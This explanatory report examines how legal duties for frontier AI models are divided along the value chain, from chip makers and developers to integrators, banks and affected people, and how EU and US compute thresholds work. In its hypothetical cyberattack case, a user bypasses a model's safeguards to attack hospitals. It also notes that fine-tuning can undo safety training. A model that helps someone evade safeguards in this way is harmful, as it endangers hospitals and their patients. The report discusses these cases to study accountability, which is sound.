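# Governance obligations for developers of frontier AI models across the value chain

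## Who is in the value chain of a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is trained on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can write, program, summarise documents and do many other tasks without separate training for each. Only a few companies train such models, and most people encounter them in products and services such as office software, customer-service chats and bank lending. Other companies supply the chips, computing power or data, adapt the model, or build products around it. All these companies together make up the model's value chain. Legislators in the European Union, the United States and Asia have begun to put legal duties on them, and much of the dispute over such laws is about which company should have which duties.

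In a hypothetical value chain, a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 arithmetic operations. A software firm trains that model further, with 2×10^22 operations, and sells the result as a loan-screening tool. A bank uses the tool, and a cloud company hosts both the model and the tool. A loan applicant deals only with the bank and has probably never heard of the other three companies.

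*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the real AI supply chain as a network. Chips, data and models flow from "upstream" organisations to "downstream" ones, and some things flow back, as when a developer uses data from a product's users to improve the underlying model. The researchers started with 36 model providers and searched public documents for links between organisations, finding about 9,700 organisations in some 13,000 documents. The count is rough because private deals leave no public trace, the search covers large model providers best, and more than half of the names drop out once the researchers exclude organisations that hardly appear in the data.

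### From the chip maker to the loan applicant

Suppliers are furthest upstream. Nvidia and AMD design the specialised processors, and TSMC manufactures them. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy processors in bulk and rent out computing power for training and running models. Data firms such as Scale AI and Mercor find, produce and label the examples from which models learn. A few companies dominate several of these markets, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who has a stake in AI supply chains, describes the big cloud companies as indispensable to nearly everyone downstream. A cloud company can see how much capacity a customer rents and for how long, and it can stop serving that customer, but it would not ordinarily know why the loan tool turned somebody down. A data firm can change what goes into the training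 set, which indirectly influences everything built on it, but it has no say over the finished model.

The developer makes most of the choices that shape the model, including its design, training data and built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and yields a "base model" with broad abilities. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer knows better than anyone where the model failed in testing, but results on tests before release do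 not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. The developer of a general-purpose model also mostly cannot know what its customers' customers will do with it.

A modifier changes someone else's model, usually by training it further on material from one field. An integrator builds a model into a product and decides what the product is for. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a medical device company that puts a ready-made diagnostic model into a tool for clinicians. The software firm in the loan case is both a modifier and an integrator. It knows what its tool is meant to do and what it added, and it can change the added training, the screens a loan officer sees and the score at which the tool recommends refusal. It knows only what the developer chose to disclose about the original training.

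The deployer is the organisation that uses the product under its own authority. In this example it is the bank, but it could also be a hospital or a public agency. The deployer decides who operates the tool, on which cases, with what input data, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. It knows its own customers and procedures, but may not know about weaknesses that the developer discovered two steps earlier in the chain.

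The affected person, the loan applicant, is at the end of the value chain. The applicant had no part in producing the decision and cannot change the tool, but knows whether the facts behind the decision were right, which the companies may not.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the whole. They give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to travel down the chain. Companies keep it confidential, or they do not realise that they have created the risk, or the risk arises only when one company's component meets another's and so does not exist until somebody uses the product. This is an argument from how the chain is organised, with no survey of companies behind it, and Microsoft, which is both a cloud company and a model developer, funded the project. But others divide the knowledge in much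 the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) credits model providers with more technical expertise and resources, and the companies downstream with a better grasp of the setting in which people use the product. (Readers who turn to Reed and colleagues should know that their "deployer" is the company in the middle that adapts the model. In the EU's law, and here, the deployer is the bank.)

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI does research, provides models to others and runs its own chatbot. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all supply chips or cloud computing, and all four are also among the 36 model providers that Cen and colleagues started with. SpaceX trains its own models and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, also rents out data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which makes it a supplier to two of its competitors. What a "developer"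 or "supplier" should do therefore depends on the company's role in a particular product, and that role may differ in the next product.

### The model and the product built on it

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. Most are "weights", which determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A loan officer cannot use these numbers directly. To turn the model into a product, somebody has to add an interface, a connection to the bank's records, and perhaps a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs.

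The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, relies on this distinction and uses the word "system" for the product. Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further components, "such as for example a user interface". *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into many different systems. GPT-5 is such a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are products that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The European Commission regards an agent as typically a system containing at least one general-purpose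 model.

The distinction matters for responsibility because the same model can power both a loan tool and an app that writes children's stories, and the two products carry quite different dangers. It also matters because the fault behind a bad loan decision could lie in the developer's weights, the software firm's extra training, the cut-off score the firm wrote into the program, or what a bank employee typed.

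### Training compute, fine-tuning and open weights

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Lawmakers use it to decide which models are large enough for the strictest rules, since developers can estimate it before anyone has used the model. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) offers two ways to estimate it. One goes by the hardware:

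C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the share of that peak achieved. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission's worked examples assume that training achieves half the peak. At that rate, the software firm's 2×10^22 operations would take about 11,200 chip-hours, or a little over a week on 64 chips. The developer's 3×10^26 operations, 15,000 times as many, would take about 169 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 100,000 chips.

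The other method estimates training compute without information about the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of "tokens" (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text would take about 3×10^26 operations to train.

The research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1×10^25 operations and xAI's Grok-3, from 2025, at 4.6×10^26. The invented model falls between them, much nearer to Grok-3. Developers seldom publish such figures. When Epoch AI has only a model's benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

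Which computing counts toward a model's total is a matter of convention. For the largest models, the Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. In distillation, where a "parent" model's outputs are used to train a smaller model, it also excludes the parent's original training. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from computing outside its own total, and two models with equal totals may differ considerably in what they can do.

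Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, typically on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images or past loan files. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it, and that the developer need not know who will fine-tune it or for what. But the two often cooperate. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the developer provides the base model and the computers for fine-tuning, while the downstream firm provides specialised data and expertise. It gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data.

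An adaptation that uses little computing can still have a large effect. Wang and colleagues note that adaptation after training can make the same model behave in markedly different ways, and harmful material in the fine-tuning data can undo safety training. An integrator can also adapt a model without fine-tuning or otherwise changing its weights, by steering it with written instructions or connecting it to a database.

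Who can fine-tune a model and who can monitor its use depend on how the developer releases it. With a closed-weight model, customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, block a customer or replace the model with a corrected version. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. This helps researchers and smaller companies that could not pay for the original training. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and the *International AI Safety Report* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places particular emphasis on decisions made before release, such as which data to train on, because the developer cannot revise them in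 copies that are already public and can hardly trace those copies.

"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open-source". Under the Commission's guidelines, a model whose licence permits only research use does not count as open-source, even if anyone can download it.

### Duties, liability and promises

Obligations on these companies come in three kinds, which differ in when they apply and in who can enforce them.

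Some duties apply before any harm occurs, such as those to test a model, document it, report incidents or tell customers about its limits. A company that neglects one breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong, and it answers to a regulator. An example of such a duty would be a rule that somebody must check the loan tool for errors before the bank switches it on. Wang and colleagues are generally sceptical of rules aimed at the model itself, but they accept that early intervention matters most where the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible, because a later remedy may be inadequate.

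Under liability law, a person who has been harmed can sue for compensation, and the court decides which company pays. In product liability, the branch of law that deals with defective goods, a claimant can often sue every company in the chain of sale and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Liability law doesn't list precautions in advance, but the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to take some.

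Voluntary commitments are promises that no law requires. The main example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and reduce severe risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, described risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary, with a few regulatory regimes beginning to make parts of it mandatory.

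The boundary between voluntary commitments and legal duties is therefore shifting, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already has elements of both. Providers may decline to sign the code, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether they follow the code. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in another way and explain why their measures suffice, and they can expect more requests for information.

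## On what grounds should a duty fall on one company rather than another?

A legislature that requires someone to test a model, document its limits or watch for misuse must also decide which company has to do it. People who write about this rarely want one company to do everything, but they disagree about how to assign each duty, and the same duty can fall on different companies depending on which of the usual principles is applied.

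### Control, foreseeability, benefit and capability

Teichmann finds four principles in the EU AI Act and in the literature on risk regulation. The most familiar is control. The more a company decides about how a product works, the more it should do to prevent harm. Product safety law puts the main duties on manufacturers for this reason. Likewise, the developer is responsible for the model and the bank for how its staff use the loan tool. A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, and Teichmann accepts that some duties then become impractical for it. But the developer controlled the decision to publish, so the principle can hardly excuse it from everything that follows.

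Under the principle of foreseeability, a duty belongs to the company that can reasonably expect a harm and prevent it. A developer can expect that its language model will sometimes produce disinformation or help someone write malware. An employer with an automated hiring tool should expect discrimination, and a hospital should expect some doctors to trust a diagnostic tool too much. The principle has to include harms that a competent company would have found, because otherwise a company could escape a duty by not testing. Reed and colleagues doubt that even this version will work for long with AI agents, which can cause harm in ways that nobody predicted.

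The benefit principle puts the burden on those who profit. Teichmann argues that a bank that saves money by automating its credit scoring should spend some of the saving on training its staff and monitoring the tool. This is a fair argument about who should pay, but a poor guide to who should do the work, because the developer, the integrator and the bank all profit, and a company's profits are no measure of its ability to find a fault.

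One ground for assigning a duty to a company is its capability, meaning its expertise, money and technical access. A developer can discover that its model repeats personal data from the training set and retrain the model or filter its answers, which most customers cannot do. A hospital can check a diagnostic tool against its own patients' records, but no developer could do that for every hospital. Used alone, however, this principle would reward incompetence, because a less capable firm would have fewer duties even if it sold tools for lending or medicine.

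Teichmann expects the four principles to work together and does not rank them. If a developer and a modifier disagree about who should fix a problem, he would ask which of them controls the affected aspect of the model and which can fix the problem. This helps as long as the same company meets both conditions.

### The cheapest avoider

The single test in law and economics is that a duty should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, so that society spends as little as possible on accidents and precautions combined.

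A duty can be assigned to the company that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost, known as the least-cost avoider. Suppose a model sometimes reveals personal data, and the developer could fix this for $2 million. If 200 firms build products on the model and each would need a $50,000 filter to get the same protection, the filters would cost $10 million in total, so the duty would fall on the developer. With only 20 firms, the filters would cost $1 million, and the duty would fall on the firms. Frontier models have many customers, which may explain why economic analyses tend to identify developers as the least-cost avoiders, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports. But this test requires someone to know the costs, and a regulator writing rules for products that don't exist yet will often have to guess.

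Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the cheapest cost avoider test no longer works at all. In traditional accidents, the person who could most easily prevent the harm was often also best placed to weigh the costs and benefits. In automated lending, the loan officer has no real control over the risks in the underlying system, but looks like the cheapest cost avoider because they are closest to the decision. Segal would place liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the actor best able to observe and manage the risk across all cases. Signs of such an actor include control over training data, model design and monitoring, and the ability to see results for the whole population.

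This looks more like a reason to correct how courts apply the old test than to abandon it, since an officer who cannot see a pattern could never have avoided it easily. Segal's signs may also be split between companies. In lending, for example, the developer has the training data and the bank has the results.

A more practical rule comes from voluntary guidance by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a company take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to do something useful, could develop that ability, or has substantially more of either than others in the value chain. Because the rule covers ability that a company could develop, the company can't avoid a task by claiming ignorance that it could have remedied.

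The developer's duties on the resulting list include running tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers should also identify foreseeable misuse, take precautions against it, and tell their customers what they need to know. Downstream companies should assess the risks of their own application, ask the developer for missing information, and report any serious flaw that could affect other customers. Under this rule, two companies can be responsible for the same task. That is sensible advice for companies that want to be careful, but a statute that imposes fines would have to specify whether one company's test relieves the other of its duty to test.

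### The case for duties on the developer

Only the developer can change the original training. An integrator can filter the answers or train the model further, but cannot remove bad material from the data the developer used.

A flaw in a model also spreads to the products built on it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that if a facial recognition service performs poorly on some demographic groups, every application that relies on it inherits the bias. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, compares this to what reliability engineers call common-mode failure, in which backup copies are useless because they all have the same defect. In most institutions, several people handle an important judgment, and one can catch another's mistake. A model puts much of that judgment into one set of weights, so a systematic error reaches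 every product at once unless somebody downstream catches it.

Small firms also cannot run all the necessary tests, because finding out whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack takes specialists and close access to the model. Even if a hundred integrators could run these tests, they would be repeating the same work.

There is a less obvious argument too, which comes from economic theory. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that first invests in safety and a specialist firm that then adds to it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. With equal costs, an even split of the revenue and convenient units, their profits are:

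Developer's profit = s − g²

Specialist firm's profit = s − (s − g)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist firm each contribute 0.5 to the safety of the finished product, since anything beyond that costs a company more than it earns. Suppose the law requires only the specialist firm to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.9. The developer can then contribute nothing and still count on 0.9, because the firm earns slightly more by making up the whole amount than by leaving the market. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

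| Rule | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Firm must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 1 and firm 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With suitable standards for both companies, safety doubles in this example and both earn more, because each can rely on the other's effort. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire under a wide range of assumptions, though a strict enough standard for the specialist firm can still raise safety. The result is purely theoretical and depends on a regulator that can measure safety on a single scale and on customers who pay more for a safer product, neither of which can be safely assumed for frontier models. Still, it counts against the intuitive idea that a modest rule for product makers must be better than none.

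Duties on the developer may not be enough. Despite the warning about common-mode failure, Singhal argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it, so work on the model alone cannot establish it. A developer can influence what happens downstream by monitoring how customers fine-tune its model and keeping its safeguards in place. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) cautions that many such duties would be impractical for open models and that some customers would evade them. A developer that fears being blamed might also forbid all modifications, including those that many customers have good reasons to make.

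### The case for duties downstream

Most harms depend on what people do with a model. Wang and colleagues cite a legal document with invented content, code with security holes and a discriminatory lending decision. Each comes under a different body of law with its own experts. A rule for the model itself would have to leave out nearly everything that makes these uses risky and would rely instead on what the uses have in common, such as the model's size or training compute. Wang and colleagues describe such rules as broad in scope but shallow in substance.

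One argument against placing a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model is that it often cannot foresee what its customers will do with the model, whereas the developer of a credit-scoring system built for one purpose can. Nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone, or computer makers for harms that people plan on their laptops.

The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks. The developer of a closed-weight model can refuse individual requests, which gives it much more control than a phone maker has over a call. Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt developers, noting that they keep access to the core of the system and that a few of them have immense market power. A developer can also foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each product. It may never hear of a particular loan tool, but it knows that people use language models to assess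 other people.

The objection is strongest against a duty to prevent every bad outcome. It is much weaker against a duty to record how the model was trained, or to tell customers about known weaknesses, because the developer can do both without knowing what any customer intends. But if only developers had duties, a firm could put a well-tested model to a reckless use without breaking any rule.

### The accountability horizon

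Cobbe and colleagues doubt that companies can find out what they need to know, which both sides of this argument tend to assume. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the businesses those deal with. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes.

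In the loan example, the bank knows the software firm and may know which developer's model the firm uses, but it is unlikely to know who labelled the developer's training data. The developer knows the software firm as a customer but may never have heard of the bank. A company may also know who the others are without knowing what they did. *Position is Power* (2025) considers system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types a question. Each company in the chain can add its own, and those further down often don't know that the earlier prompts exist.

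Any duty to assess risk is limited by how far a company can see along the supply chain. A good assessment requires knowledge of how the developer made the model and how people will use the product, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company knows enough about both. Their conclusion that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for governing these supply chains seems too strong. They list ways for companies to see further, such as identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse and legal duties to disclose, although they warn that monitoring reveals only a step or two more. They were also writing about a draft of the AI Act under which a firm several steps downstream could have become responsible for training it had no part in. The final Act gives duties to model providers as well, including a duty to inform the companies that build on their models. Cobbe and colleagues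 base their argument on how such chains work, with illustrative cases, but they don't measure how far real companies can see. Cen and colleagues still describe the evidence on relationships between companies in the chain as underdeveloped.

Companies also create part of the problem. Large providers offer smaller customers take-it-or-leave-it standard contracts. Cobbe and colleagues write that in these contracts, providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through its use. A contract is therefore weak evidence of who is in control. In data protection cases, the EU's highest court has consistently given more weight to the facts than to what the parties agreed.

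### When everyone has a share

Dividing a duty among companies because none of them sees the whole chain risks each doing its part while nobody deals with the problem. The developer tests its model for general bias and explains that it cannot test every use. The software firm relies on the developer's documents, and the bank follows the software firm's instructions. If the bias arises only from the combination of the firm's added training and the bank's applicants, all three may have met their legal obligations.

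*No One to Blame* (2026) describes how several teams in a single organisation share responsibility until nobody can identify one person who must answer for the outcome. Computer ethicists call this the problem of "many hands". The paper finds similar gaps in accountability between organisations, which also actively shift blame onto one another.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion about sharing. The paper argues that if the developer and the deployer are both liable for a harm that either could have reduced, they have a reason to cooperate on the solution, and that a developer should escape liability only if it has disclosed enough about what went into its system. The two views are compatible because a duty can be shared in two ways. Each company can owe only its own portion, which may leave some risks that no company has to address, or each can owe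 the whole duty, which avoids that gap but may make a small integrator answer for a fault it could neither see nor repair. Reed and colleagues propose a middle course in which the company using the AI remains primarily responsible and the others have duties according to their contribution to the risk, their knowledge, their control and their capacity to prevent it. This gives an injured person a first company to pursue, although the four criteria can conflict, as Teichmann's can.

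### A biased loan decision

Suppose that the loan-screening tool turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same incomes and repayment records. All three companies controlled something that could have caused this, and all make money from the tool. A court that applies the cheapest-avoider test carelessly would single out the loan officer, who sees one file at a time and cannot notice a pattern.

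The Berkeley rule works better, at least for deciding who should look for the bias, which appears only in loan data. The software firm can test the tool on past loan files before selling it, and the bank can compare refusal rates once the tool is in use. The developer has more expertise than either but has no loan decisions to examine. Foreseeability supports the same answer, because anyone who sells or buys a credit-scoring tool should expect a risk of discrimination.

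Repairing the tool is a different task, and responsibility for it depends on which company controls the source of the bias. If the software firm's training or its cut-off score caused the bias, the firm must correct it. If the original model caused it, the firm may be able to compensate within its own product, but other lenders' tools will still have the flaw until the developer removes it.

Often nobody knows the cause. *Position is Power* reports that an organisation that notices bias cannot tell whether it comes from its own system prompt, from somebody else's earlier in the chain, or from the two combined. None of the principles identifies who should pay to investigate. Colorado's 2026 law apportions fault between developers and deployers in such discrimination cases, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports, but a court needs evidence of the cause to do so. The bank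 can at least stop using the tool without knowing the cause.

### A large cyberattack

In the other case, one of the developer's customers bypasses the model's safeguards and has it find weaknesses in several hospitals' computer systems and write code to exploit them.

Here the cheapest avoider is the attacker, who only has to refrain. The essay *principles for product liability with application to ai* argues more generally that a design change that protects careless users is often worth its cost, because the manufacturer makes it once and spares every user constant care. But a change that protects against malicious users often isn't, because an intelligent opponent can adapt to each new defence. This argument works if the law can reach the attacker, but it is much less convincing for an anonymous group abroad, which has little reason to fear a lawsuit and could never pay for the damage.

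The severity of the harm and the developer's capability should therefore decide this case. The developer can test for such abilities before release, watch for suspicious accounts and block them. It may not foresee this particular attack, but it cannot credibly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Singhal notes that leading developers already track misuse in cybersecurity under their own safety frameworks.

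Wang and colleagues doubt the value of rules for models but would allow them if rules about uses are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rule exceed its costs. Their main example is biological weapons, where an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. A cyberattack requires neither, so there are fewer obstacles outside the model, and in that respect the case for a duty on the developer is stronger.

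How much the developer must do is still open. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that a developer will argue in court that a user who defeats the safeguards has broken the chain of causation, and suggests that the developer might then have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient. There is no agreed measure of "sufficient". Security staff at the same hospitals may ask the model to find the same weaknesses to repair them, so a developer that refuses all such requests also does harm.

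The answer is even less clear if the attacker uses an integrator's programming tool. The developer sees requests from the integrator's account but not who sent them. The integrator knows its customer but may not recognise a dangerous request. Because neither company can reliably stop an attacker alone, a duty to block attackers would achieve little unless the two also had a duty to warn each other.

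## Which developers should carry the heaviest duties?

A duty to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons suits a company that trains on 100,000 chips, but would make little sense for a university group with a small language model. Legislators therefore need a way to identify which developers should have such duties, preferably before anyone uses the model. Laws and bills so far rely on four criteria: how much computing went into the model, what it can do in tests, how many people use it, and how much money the company earns or spends.

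### The thresholds in EU and US law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower of the EU's two compute thresholds. The Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose.

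The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has additional duties.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption at the same time by arguing that the model is less capable than its size suggests. According to the European Commission, a provider that loses this argument has the extra duties from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include parameter count, benchmark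 results and number of users.

In the United States the usual threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times higher. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. California's SB 53 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

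Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, keeps the 10^26 threshold but adds a spending test to the revenue test and has two tiers. Both tiers use figures from the preceding 36 months. The lower tier's revenue figure, $50 million over three years, averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of New York's. The spending figure, more than the revenue figure, keeps small companies out.

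| Test | Threshold | The example developer, at 3×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Meets it |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Meets it 30 times over |
| New York and California, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Meets it three times over |
| New York and California, large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | Depends on revenue |
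| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations and, over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending | Depends on revenue and spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | The same, with more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending | Depends on revenue and spending |

Modifiers have a separate EU test, which compares their added computing with a third of the original model's.

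### Working out the example

Written more exactly, the rule of thumb for a language model's training compute counts only "active" parameters:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With 10^12 parameters, all of them active, and 5×10^13 training tokens, training the example developer's model takes about 3×10^26 operations.

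On a ten-week training run, the model would pass the EU threshold on the third day and the US one in the fourth week. The developer knows the planned size of the run in advance, so it has to consider its duties before the model reaches either threshold. The EU's two-week deadline starts when the developer learns that the model will cross the threshold, and the US definitions cover a company as soon as it begins such a run.

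The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a tenth of the parameters were active, the same formula would give 3×10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and below the American one. An advertised total, such as "a trillion parameters", is therefore not enough to determine which laws apply.

Training after the main run can also push a model over the compute threshold. The New York and federal texts both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good results. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. If it took 20 percent, a model with 9×10^25 operations of pre-training would end at about 1.13×10^26.

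A regulator cannot determine the developer's finances from the compute figure alone. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 169 million chip-hours in the example cost about $340 million, well short of the bill's $1 billion threshold. But the bill also counts three years of spending on research, security and evaluation, so a regulator would need the accounts of the developer and its affiliates. It would also need to know whether the model is on the EU market and whether anyone develops, deploys or operates it in New York.

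For the largest companies, the answer is fairly easy to guess. Anthropic, for example, has probably spent more than $10 billion on development over 36 months. An entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although some of that pays for answering customers' requests, which the bill's definition of development spending does not appear to include.

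The harder case is a start-up that has spent $4 billion on an equally large model and earned $30 million. In the EU, it would have the full duties for systemic risk. It would not be a "large" developer under either the state laws or the federal bill, because its revenue is too low. Leaving it out of that category is odd if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, since a model can be stolen or go wrong in the laboratory before it earns anything.

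### Why not test for capability or count users?

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, but Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons not to base the law on dangerous abilities instead. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if a bad test result brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to run the test.

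The last of these is the most serious, but it rules out capability only as the first criterion. Once compute has triggered a developer's duty to test, the results can determine its other duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

The number of users instead measures how many people a fault would reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold makes sense for the biased loan tool, where the damage grows with the number of banks, and for attacks on a widely used system, which could disrupt thousands of businesses even if the model can't provide information about weapons. It works badly for the hospital cyberattack, which a single user could carry out. A company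 also learns its user numbers only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run themselves.

### The objections to compute

Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated its threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, nothing in the machine-learning literature singles out models trained with that much compute as likely to cause a catastrophe.

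Any fixed compute threshold gradually becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose researchers find a training method that halves the computing needed for the same result. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations can then do what previously took 10^26, and it falls outside the US definitions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that accounts for such gains. But to use it, a regulator would have to know how efficient each company's methods are, and companies guard those methods closely.

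Small models can also acquire abilities from large ones. Distillation, which the Commission's count largely ignores, is one way. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that distillation, fine-tuning and specialised smaller models may quickly turn compute into a poor proxy for risk, and they ask the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.)

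OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models probably took less than 10^25 operations to train, so even the EU's systemic-risk threshold, a tenth of the American one, would not cover them.

A model's performance also depends on how much computing it gets in use. Since o1, developers have built models that work through a problem before answering, and these do better on many tasks with more time. A company can also run dozens of small models in parallel on parts of one task. Neither method adds to the computing used in training, so a company can make a product considerably more powerful without bringing it any closer to a threshold.

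How to count training compute is also partly unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice, and how to treat a small model whose design a larger, regulated model discovered. The Commission's guidelines settle some such questions. The New York and federal definitions cover the original run and later modifications but leave much of the detail open. States could adopt different answers, and a company close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose the most convenient method.

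### Compute as a first filter

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the best defence of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission. They also accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They still consider compute the best available proxy before release. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can help verify it without seeing the developer's secrets. More compute also costs more, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

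Other candidates do worse on at least one of these points. Benchmark results arrive late, user numbers arrive even later, and revenue is a poor guide to what the model is like. Erben and colleagues would therefore use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, not to track a fixed level of capability over the years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* likewise treats compute as an initial metric, and *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns against relying on it alone.

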